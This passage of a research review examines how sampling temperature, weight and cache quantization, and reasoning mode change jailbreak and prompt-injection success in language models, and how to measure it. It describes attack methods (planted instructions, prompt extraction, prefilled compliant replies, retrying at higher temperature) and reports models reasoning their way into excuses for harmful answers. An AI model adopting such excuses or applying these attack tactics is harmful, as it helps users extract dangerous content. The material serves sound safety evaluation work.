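| Judge's temperature during the search | Up to 30 points for one attack with the larger judge, at most 8 otherwise |
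| Target's temperature in the evaluation, from 0 to 1 | At most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Target's temperature during the search, from 0 to 1 | At most 14 points on smaller models; a rise of up to 18 on the 70-billion-parameter model |

According to the paper's introduction, a higher judge temperature inflates ASR, but ASR falls in the detailed results. The fall makes sense under the stricter rule, because a judge that marks a borderline reply as harmful 90% of the time will mark it as harmful ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this inconsistency, but the judge's verdicts can still be wrong.

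Monteuuis and colleagues write that most papers neither fix nor report the target model's temperature, but they give no count. They conclude that it need not be reported in the evaluation, because changing it did not alter the ranking of attacks. That reasoning doesn't apply to a study of temperature itself, where a change of 18 points would be a substantial result. The precision of their results is also unclear, because the paper describes a test set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. Their charts vary one temperature while holding the other at 0.5, so they don't show how an attack tuned at 0 performs at 1.

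### Missing answers, hidden filters and separate models

A model can use up its token limit on reasoning before it starts to answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training and testing reasoning models, recommends checking how often this happens before trusting any score. In an attack test, an unfinished reply usually counts as a failed attack. If attacks succeed in 30% of finished replies but 20% of all replies are cut off, the ASR drops to 24% and reasoning looks safer than it is. A keyword check can make the opposite error and count an empty answer as a successful attack, because it contains no refusal phrase. Kaplan allowed 8,000 tokens per reply, asked again up to three times when the model ran out of tokens, and reported unanswered questions separately.

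The tester must also choose whether to judge only the final answer or the reasoning as well. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes tests that label only the final answer. A judge that also reads the reasoning assesses extra text that exists only when reasoning mode is on.

Hosted models, unlike open-weight ones, may have filters that a tester cannot see or turn off. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their results on proprietary models as measurements of whole systems. A filter can hide a real effect even if it works the same way at both settings. If it stops nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, a fall from 40% to 20% in the model's own failure rate appears as a fall from 4% to 2%. A filter that behaves differently at the two settings could create a difference even if the model's own failure rate is the same at both.

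They also let a tester confirm that two modes share the same weights. Without that confirmation, the tester cannot attribute a difference between the modes to reasoning. *SafeRBench* (2025) uses Qwen-3 because a tester can turn reasoning on or off within the same model.

### Several attacks in one conversation

Attacks within the same conversation share a topic, a history and often a strategy, so their outcomes tend to be similar. Five attacks in one conversation therefore carry less information than five separate conversations with one attack each. If every conversation contains $m$ attacks and the outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the ASR is larger than it would be for independent attacks by a factor of

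$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If 1,000 attacks are spread evenly over 200 conversations and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the measured attack success rate (ASR) is three times what it would be for independent attacks. The data then give as much information as about 333 independent attacks. At an ASR of 40%, the 95% margin of error grows from 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points. If the outcomes within each conversation were always identical, the 1,000 attacks would give only as much information as 200 independent ones. Cisco's multi-turn data have this clustered structure.

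On one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored clustering. The usual remedy is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole conversations, keeping the results from both settings together if the design is paired. Repeated replies to one request also form a cluster, so 100 replies to each of 50 requests still cover only 50 requests.

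### What a study must state

A reader can use a comparison of settings only if the study states:

- the exact model version, where it ran, and whether both settings used the same weights
- the value of every setting, including those held constant, along with the token limit, system prompt and any known filters
- whether both settings faced the same requests, which setting the attack was tuned on, and how many tries, turns and restarts the attacker had
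- whether the ASR counts attempts, conversations or requests, and how many successes or verdicts each one needed
- which judge scored the replies, at what temperature, whether it read the reasoning, and how often it was wrong at each setting
- how many replies were cut off, blocked by a filter or rerouted to another model
- the difference between settings, with a confidence interval that accounts for pairing and clustering, and the smallest difference the test could have detected

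## Experiments that vary temperature

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that changing only the decoding settings could undo refusals in the open-weight chat models of the time, but their main figure also included the effect of many retries. Later studies found that temperature matters for some models. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which tests random edits to prompts, reports that raising the temperature increased the attack success rate even without edits. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama-based models always had a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7, while the Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference.

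In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), Llama2-7b-chat failed only at the lower temperature, refusing a request at 0.9 and answering it at 0.7. One reply at each setting can't show whether the lower temperature caused the failure, because the model might sometimes have answered at 0.9 too.

### Flip rates for plain requests

Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (first posted December 2025, revised October 2026) tested four models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests contained no jailbreak text. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-p and top-k turned off. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

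For each prompt $p$, Larsen calculated a Safety Stability Index (SSI), which is the share of replies that have the most common label:

$$\text{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of replies with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of replies. Five refusals out of five give an index of 1, while three refusals and two partial answers give 0.6. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that complied every time would also score 1.

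Larsen's simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts whose label changes at least once. The table shows it for the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

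The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0, with more than half of that rise occurring by 0.3. Operators who choose a low but nonzero temperature for consistency therefore get much less consistency than they would from greedy decoding. The mean SSI fell only from 0.977 to 0.942 because most prompts never flipped.

Many of the flips were also fairly mild. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with a mean SSI of 0.568, while the 15 requests about self-harm averaged 0.990. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword, so these groups are rough. Over all 20 replies per prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped, or 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals.

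The choice of judge also made some difference. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies from two of the models and agreed with Claude 89.1% of the time. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The discarded replies probably include borderline answers as well as judging mistakes, so the drop is not a measure of judge error.

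Replies became less consistent at higher temperatures, but full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that more random sampling made the text less coherent, so it failed to give the help requested. A judge can also make more mistakes on garbled text. The score gap is another possible explanation, because extra randomness will produce more refusals if a model usually answers a request, and the copyright requests in this test had a compliance rate of 45.9%. Larsen did not test these explanations against each other, so the low figure is weak evidence that a high temperature makes a model safer.

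### Why replies flip at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so a flip at temperature 0 must have another cause. Larsen compared the five greedy replies to each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical replies for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. The likely cause is small rounding differences that arise when a server processes requests in batches. If these differences change an early token, a refusal can turn into an answer.

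The judge caused some of the flips. Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1, and it sometimes labeled identical replies differently. This happened for 1 of the 643 prompts where Llama gave five identical replies, and for 9 of the 154 where Qwen 2.5 did. So the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. It may have caused more, since it may also have been inconsistent about replies that differed by only a word or two.

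Very small disturbances can change greedy replies even on software that reproduces them exactly. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from each of two small models and got the same text every time. Kaya then rounded the weights of three models to 8 bits, which hardly changed the probabilities the models gave to ordinary text. Only 7% to 35% of the replies stayed identical, and the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of requests. Labels changed in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Kaya had started each reply with a few words of compliance, which leaves many replies close to the boundary between refusing and answering, so labels would probably change less often for plain requests.

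### Temperature and quantization together

Rounding weights in this way is called quantization. It lets a model run in less memory, and operators often choose it at the same time as the temperature. Because quantization changes the weights slightly, it is not strictly an inference-time setting, and comparing the original model with the quantized one does not hold the weights fixed.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, asked whether quantization and temperature make each other's effects on safety worse. They ran nine models from six families at three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1, covering 161 of the 162 possible combinations. A panel of six judge models scored the roughly 322,000 replies.

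Even where the average ASR changed only modestly with temperature, decisions became much less stable in vulnerable models, with a flip rate of up to 53.0% at a temperature of 1. Quantization to 4 bits left the ASR the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest harm was in SmolLM3-3B, initially the weakest model, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal also calculated an index of whether changing temperature and quantization together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and the combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum. The two changes therefore do not appear to compound systematically, although the result could differ for a particular model.

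*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), published the same month, is less reassuring about 4-bit models. It compared 51 combinations of model and precision with the decoding settings fixed. Eleven of these were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common quantization methods. In seven of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while scores for text quality held steady or improved. But according to the judge, the refusal rate changed by no more than 3 points in any of the six models in Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format.

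The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Prasad and Pal report the attack success rate, while Kadadekar reports refusals, and a small model can fail to refuse without giving any useful help. The studies also tested different sets of models.

Kaya's experiments suggest a further reason. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts in its original form and with 34.8% after 4-bit quantization. The quantized model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less resistant after quantization in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The original model went on to give harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit version 24.2%. Human labels suggested a rise of 19 points, but with a wide margin of error.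 Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya tested whether any error of that size would have the same effect by adding random errors as large as the real rounding errors to Llama and Qwen2.5. The effects of these random errors averaged close to zero. When Kaya reversed the real errors, so that every weight moved the opposite way, the estimated shift changed sign, and when Kaya doubled them, the shift grew. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, and two quantized copies of one model can behave differently even at the same number of bits. Kaya recommends testing each copy against its original. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that one model became more deceptive and fulfilled more harmful requests at 4 bits, but fulfilled slightly fewer at 8 bits.

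Operators can also quantize the key-value cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it counts as an inference-time setting. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts and found no number of bits that was safe for every model. With a low-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although it predicted text almost as well as before. One 8-bit format caused a flip rate of 30.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B, about 150 times the rate with a simulated 8-bit format that spaced its values evenly.

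Among these studies, only Prasad and Pal varied temperature and precision in one grid. Kaya used greedy decoding for the main results, but found in a side test that sampling changed more labels than 4-bit quantization. A safety test at one precision and temperature 0 can therefore miss changes caused by temperature and changes caused by precision.

### Temperature under attack

An attack changes the token scores before temperature acts on them, so results for plain requests may not apply to attacks. Hughes and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on Best-of-N, their 2024 attack that randomly alters requests. Its ASR fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points when the target models ran at temperature 0. The attack could still work at that setting because each altered prompt produces new token scores, even when the model adds no randomness.

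In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, randomly editing prompts generally lowered the attack success rate when the model was already sampling its replies. Deleting characters was an exception, and raised the rate further for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested three attacks that search for an effective prompt. They mainly asked whether an ordinary system prompt, such as one that gives the model a personality, changes the model's resistance. They prepared the attacks against models with no persona, then sent the same prompts to models with one of five personas. In a separate test, they varied the temperature of Llama-2-7B from 0 to 1, using 50 harmful requests.

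For an attack that uses the model's token probabilities to improve its prompts, the ASR without a persona rose from 2% (1 of 50 requests) at temperature 0 to 20% (10 of 50) at temperature 1. The ASR differed widely between personas at temperature 0, and was 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. These differences narrowed as the temperature rose. For another attack, which evolves hand-written prompts over many generations, all the personas had an ASR of 16% to 18% at temperature 0, and the differences between them grew at higher temperatures. The last attack, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, showed no clear trend, and its ASR never exceeded 18%.

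Park and colleagues suggest that sampling noise partly hides the differences between personas in the first case. In the second, they think the attack prompt largely determines the replies under greedy decoding, so a persona has little influence until sampling weakens the prompt's effect.

The softmax formula offers a simpler explanation of both patterns, since greedy decoding uses only the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gap. If refusal scores 1 higher than the answer without a persona and 1 lower with it, the model answers 0% of the time without the persona and 100% with it under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, the rates are 27% and 73%. If the persona instead only reduces refusal's lead from 4 to 1, greedy decoding gives 0% in both cases, while a temperature of 1 gives 1.8% and 27%. A test at temperature 0 can therefore exaggerate the effect of a system prompt or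 hide it. Park and colleagues did not measure these score gaps, so this remains a possible explanation.

Monteuuis and colleagues illustrate why temperature might matter with a hypothetical jailbreak that succeeds 10% of the time at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1. In their own experiments, changing the temperature moved results by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Most of their results also varied by up to 20 points when they changed only the attack's random seed, and one set varied by 50. They attribute part of that variation to their test set of ten prompts, where one changed outcome shifts the result by 10 points. A test of that size could easily miss a moderate effect of temperature.

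### When the average moves and when only the spread does

These results are consistent once we account for how each model responds to the prompts under greedy decoding. When a model refuses nearly all of them, sampling can only raise the ASR, and the size of the increase depends on how narrowly refusal leads. If refusal leads by 1.4, the model answers 0% of the time under greedy decoding and 20% of the time at a temperature of 1. Many leads of about that size could explain Llama-2-7B's rise from 2% to 20%. If refusal leads by 8 on every prompt, a test with a few replies per prompt will show no visible change in the ASR or the flip rate.

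When an attack already works on nearly every request, raising the temperature is more likely to lower the ASR than to raise it. In Park and colleagues' main test, the attack based on token probabilities succeeded on 98% of requests to a Mistral model at temperature 0. The ASR could rise by at most two percentage points, while a higher temperature could produce a few extra refusals or some incoherent text.

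In between, gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose that under greedy decoding, a model always answers 20 of 100 prompts and always refuses the other 80. At a temperature of 1, it answers the first group 70% of the time and the second group 7.5% of the time. The average ASR per reply is 20% at both settings, but with five replies per prompt at the higher temperature, about 42% of prompts would show a flip. Prasad and Pal describe this pattern, in which the average changes only modestly but many decisions are unstable.

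An attacker who can retry cares about the spread because one success is enough. In the same example, five tries per prompt would break 20 of the 100 prompts under greedy decoding and about 46 at a temperature of 1. Twenty tries at a temperature of 1 would break about 83. All of the increase comes from the 80 prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data.

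Larsen estimated that an attacker would need a median of two tries, and that 69% of the vulnerable prompts would succeed within five. These figures cover only the 454 pairs of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies, about 13% of all pairs. A median of two also means that the model complied in about half of its replies, so many of these were requests that it had never reliably refused. The estimate shows that retrying works quickly on borderline requests, but it provides little evidence about the other 87% of pairs.

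Flip rates can also miss rare compliance. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, five replies will reveal a flip in only about 5% of tests, yet an attacker with a few hundred tries would probably succeed. A flip rate from five seeds is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve. It also counts changes from answering to refusing and from refusing to answering alike, so it needs to appear alongside the ASR.

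Larsen recommends sampling one reply per prompt under greedy decoding and more as the temperature rises. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The recommendation is reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but a majority label can hide a successful attack. If a model refuses a prompt four times out of five, the majority label is "refuse", even though one reply gave the attacker what they wanted.

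### What nobody has tested

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, some of them old. Larsen tested no model above 12 billion parameters, and Park and colleagues' temperature results cover a single model from 2023. Monteuuis and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model, and its ASR rose more steadily than any other model's when they raised its temperature during the search for attacks. This may hint that size matters, but one model is not enough to establish it.

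Outsiders often cannot run the experiment on the largest commercial models, because several recent ones reject custom temperatures. This restriction also prevents an attacker from choosing the temperature, but it does not remove the randomness at the provider's setting. Developers could measure the flip rate at that setting. Anyone with enough hardware could run the full grid on large open-weight models.

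Another gap is how temperature affects multi-turn attacks. Larsen and Kaya tested single requests. Monteuuis and colleagues included one multi-turn attack among their four, but their study was not designed to show the effect of temperature at each turn. Temperature could matter more in multi-turn attacks than in single-turn tests, because an unusually helpful reply stays in the conversation and influences every later one. It could also matter less, if a persuasive attacker makes one answer so much more probable than the alternatives that sampling rarely changes the result. A test would need to repeat the same scripted conversations many times at each temperature.

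There is also little evidence about the effect of top-p on its own. Larsen turned it off, which leaves even very unlikely tokens available at a temperature of 1. Many products set a top-p limit, and a strict one could remove the rare opening words that lead to an answer. Flip rates in those products may therefore be lower than Larsen's, but confirming that would need a separate test. Larsen, Prasad and Pal, Park and colleagues, and Monteuuis and colleagues all stopped at a temperature of 1, although some services accept values up to 2.

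Reasoning further complicates these experiments because temperature affects the reasoning text as well as the answer. Larsen's published configuration limits each reply to 512 tokens but does not specify a reasoning setting for Qwen 3 8B, which can run with reasoning on or off. If reasoning was on, the limit could have cut off many replies before the answer began, and Qwen's high refusal rate and flips would be hard to compare with those of the other three models.

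## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model

Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about half as often with reasoning on as with it off. Results were less consistent in experiments with single requests. Longer reasoning made OpenAI's early reasoning models much better at ignoring planted instructions, but turning reasoning on usually made Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models more likely to answer harmful requests.

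### OpenAI's test of longer reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They requested different amounts of reasoning from the same model, but never turned it off, and compared the ASR with how much computation the model used and how much effort the attacker made. They did not train the models against these attacks or warn them in advance.

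Most of the experiments used tasks with one clearly correct outcome. In the simplest, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. When the attacker filled the block with worked examples of the wrong behaviour, more examples raised the attack success rate (ASR), but for any fixed number of examples, the ASR approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a web-browsing task, the attacker planted instructions in a page that the model had to read, and more reasoning cut the ASR to zero in most settings.

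More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, a little reasoning made the attack more successful, and only further reasoning made it fail. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction at all. A test that compared only two settings could therefore suggest that reasoning helps or hurts the attacker, depending on which two it used.

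Results for harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 prohibited requests and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each. That score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when another language model could rewrite the requests freely and use its failed attempts to improve, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the grading. The rewriting often removed the obvious harmful intent, so the target model gave general information that its policy allowed, and the grader counted this as a successful attack because it was relevant to the original request. This explanation is plausible, and more reasoning cannot fix a mismatch between grader and policy, but it remains unclear whether reasoning would have helped under a better grader.

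Forty testers also attacked o1-preview by hand at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about 1 to 22 attempts.

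The testers then tried each successful prompt at the four other levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The comparison is slightly biased in favour of longer reasoning, because the prompts tried at the lowest level had all worked at a higher one, while those tried at the highest level had worked only at lower ones. Even at the lowest level, nearly two thirds failed, so some of the original successes may have been due to chance in sampling.

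Requesting more reasoning differs from getting an unusually long chain of reasoning by chance. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers can also exploit the reasoning process by trying to make a model reason too little or waste its reasoning on something irrelevant.

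### Longer reasoning in open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing, using budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the reasoning reached the budget, their software ended it and added a cue for the final answer. If the model stopped sooner, the software added a word that prompted it to continue.

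Longer reasoning usually helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Longer reasoning also helped against prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal secret text from its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest. Wu and colleagues had told the models to ignore any instructions in the data, and they credit the gains mainly to the models having more room to identify and follow such rules.

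At every reasoning budget, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. But even the smallest budget differs from turning reasoning off. The model starts to reason and is then cut off and made to answer, which may itself make a refusal less likely.

When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, the effect reversed, and longer reasoning lowered resistance. R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning showed no sign of the planted instruction in about 90% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in below 20% with 16,000 tokens. Its resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

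If each token has at least a small chance of revealing something harmful, the risk builds up over a long piece of reasoning as it does over repeated attempts. Even without that assumption, extending the reasoning can add harmful text but never remove it. Part of the reversal therefore follows from how Wu and colleagues measured it.

When an attack affects a model's reasoning but not its final answer, the harm depends on what the attacker wants. A prompt injection is usually meant to change what the model does, so a planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no damage. In prompt extraction, a secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. For a harmful request, the reasoning may contain the instructions that the final answer withholds.

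Hiding the reasoning removes much but not all of this risk. Some models can call tools while they reason, before they give a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools, and found that a Phi-4 reasoning model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They also cite a public competition in which attackers exposed the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

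### Turning reasoning on in Qwen3

Neither of these studies compared reasoning with no reasoning. Qwen3 makes this comparison possible because its reasoning can be switched on and off. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, used this switch with harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection for testing resistance to jailbreaks. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used it mainly with standard, undisguised requests. *SafeRBench* covers a wider range of model sizes and grades how harmful each answer is.

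| Study | Requests | Judge | Model size | Harmful answers with reasoning off | With reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 2,000 from WildJailbreak | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 points |
| | | | 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 points |
| | | | 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 points |
| Latif and colleagues | 1,636 from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 points |
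| | | | 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 points |
| | | | 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 points |
| | | | 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |
| *SafeRBench* | 1,128 of its own | GPT-4o | 0.6B | Graded for risk | Graded for risk | Riskier |
| | | | Middle sizes | Graded for risk | Graded for risk | Safer |
| | | | 235B | Graded for risk | Graded for risk | Riskier |

Mao and colleagues report no significance test for their comparison. If each request received one reply per mode, and the two modes are treated as separate samples, each difference has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. All three increases exceed that margin, but the one at 14B only narrowly.

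Latif and colleagues paired the two replies to each request and counted only requests that the model answered in both modes. The increases were then 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The first three were statistically significant, and the last was borderline (p = 0.0535). Missing answers can't explain much of the pattern, since the models finished at least 98% of their replies with reasoning on.

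The size of the increase depended heavily on the judge. When Latif and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's own judge on its requests, turning reasoning on raised compliance by 14 to 22 percentage points, and the 8B model went from 37.1% to 58.6%. This judge counts any fulfilment of a request as compliance and may have a lower bar for harm. It may also have read some of the reasoning. In a related test, Latif and colleagues gave it the raw response to many of the reworded requests instead of only the text after the reasoning.

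The two studies overlap at 8B, where Mao and colleagues found an increase of 6.0 points and Latif and colleagues found one of 1.7 points. The studies used different requests and judges, and Latif and colleagues ran their 4B and 8B models at 4-bit precision. Both runs in each pair used the same weights, but reasoning could have a different effect at full precision.

*SafeRBench* conflicts with both studies on mid-sized models, where turning reasoning on lowered the average risk of the answers, made them less usable for causing harm and raised the refusal rate. These results are hard to compare with the others because the differences appear only in a chart and the measures differ. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave no recognisable refusal to 70% of the requests, but its average risk score was only about 10 out of 100, so many of its replies must have been neither refusals nor much help to an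 attacker. A judge that marks each answer as safe or unsafe could rank the two modes differently from one that averages degrees of harm.

### Applying a rule or inventing an excuse

Reasoning gives a model a chance to recall a rule and work out whether it applies. According to Zaremba and colleagues, the model must be able to separate instructions from data, a suitable rule must exist, and the model must have learned that rule and apply it correctly to an unfamiliar case. They present their results as evidence that longer reasoning helps with the last of these requirements, and they did not study its effect on the others. This fits the arithmetic and browsing tasks, where the rule was clear and the attacker mainly tried to distract the model from it. In one reasoning example they reproduce, the model considers following the attacker's pattern, notes that the text is inside the block it should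 ignore, and then solves the original problem.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble data the model saw in training, so models that are already robust gain the most. In its experiments, simple ways of adding computation greatly improved robustness only in models that were robust enough to begin with, and model size did not explain the difference.

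Reasoning can also lead a model to justify complying with a harmful request. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open-weight models that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. When given a plainly harmful request, the models often assumed an innocent purpose that the user had not mentioned, such as security testing, research or fiction. Before the reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%, and 20% to 60% of those answers followed reasoning that contained at least one such assumption.

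The models could still recognize harmful requests. They labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked for a classification. In more than 85% of the cases where the reasoning contained an excuse, it also identified the request as harmful or illegal. One model, s1.1-7B, had learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the typical excuse phrases in them.

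To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers measured s1.1-7B's internal activity as it reasoned. They tracked two patterns, one associated with complying and the other with seeing a request as harmful, which they had identified in the Qwen model that s1.1-7B was built on. In 102 cases where the reasoning contained an excuse, they regenerated that sentence until it contained none. The original sentences raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on the researchers' scale and lowered the harmfulness signal by 2.9, while the replacements changed each by 0.2 or less. Everything before the sentence was identical, so this is good evidence that the excuses changed the model's internal state.

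The link to the final answer is less certain. When Yong and Bach strengthened the harmfulness signal after an excuse, the model refused more often, but strengthening the signal might cause refusals even without an excuse. They also compared models before and after reasoning training, which changes the weights, so their results can't measure the effect of switching reasoning on, though they can explain how reasoning causes harm.

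Mao and colleagues found a similar failure in models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They divided the reasoning into recognising a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. In nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed, the model had recognised the risk but answered anyway. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. Across five models, the reasoning invented an innocent purpose for the request in 37% to 41% of these cases. In most of the others, it seemed to treat adding a warning as enough to justify answering. Models without reasoning can also attach a warning to a harmful answer, so some of these failures could occur without reasoning.

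The helpful and harmful effects can occur together. Let $r$ be the chance that a model recognises a request as harmful, $c_r$ the chance that it complies anyway, and $c_m$ the chance that it complies when it misses the harm. The overall chance of a harmful answer is

$$p = r\,c_r + (1-r)\,c_m$$

A model can get better at recognising harmful requests and still comply with more of them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that with reasoning off, a model recognises 70% of harmful requests, complies with 5% of those, and complies with 90% of the ones it misses. It gives harmful answers 30.5% of the time. If reasoning raises recognition to 90% but raises compliance after recognition to 35%, the total becomes 40.5%, and 78% of the harmful answers come after the model has recognised the problem. If training the reasoning then brought compliance after recognition back down to 5%,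 the total would fall to 13.5%, less than half the rate with reasoning off.

### Training the reasoning itself

Yong and Bach tested that possibility by adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the about 1,000 examples used to create s1.1-7B. The resulting model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in two test sets and kept its scores in mathematics and science. Its reasoning still contained an excuse in about 37% of its safe replies, but the model had become less likely to act on it.

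The kind of safety example seems to matter more than the number. Mao and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with several existing safety datasets and averaged the attack success rate over five tests. Retraining with STAR-1, the set of 1,000 examples from which Yong and Bach took their 50, lowered the average from 41.7% to 16.2%. Retraining with SafeChain, which has about 40,000 examples, left the average almost unchanged at 42.3%.

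Their own method edits the reasoning steps where a model overrides its judgement, then trains the model on the corrected reasoning. On Qwen3-32B, it lowered compliance with SORRY-Bench requests from 48.2% to 7.3%, while the score on a mathematics competition stayed at about 82%. These models can evidently refuse more requests without becoming worse at reasoning.

Whether a model's reasoning was trained on safety probably best explains the differences between models, and it may explain some of the contrast between OpenAI's models and Qwen3. Zaremba and colleagues relied on o1's knowledge of OpenAI's policies from its safety training. In the arithmetic example, the model refers to those policies before it starts on the problem. But none of these studies switched reasoning on and off in one model both before and after training its reasoning on safety. Such a test would show whether the training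 makes reasoning protective or simply makes the model refuse more in both modes.

### Other reasons for the conflict

Wu and colleagues used the same models and budgets throughout, and found gains against prompt injection and extraction but none for harmful requests, so differences in training cannot explain the contrast. In the first two tasks, the prompt states a rule and the correct behaviour is usually clear. Whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and why, so the model's reasoning can produce excuses for complying. Attack type is therefore a strong explanation for the contrast, but it can't account for the disagreement between *SafeRBench* and Latif and colleagues, since both tested mainly direct harmful requests.

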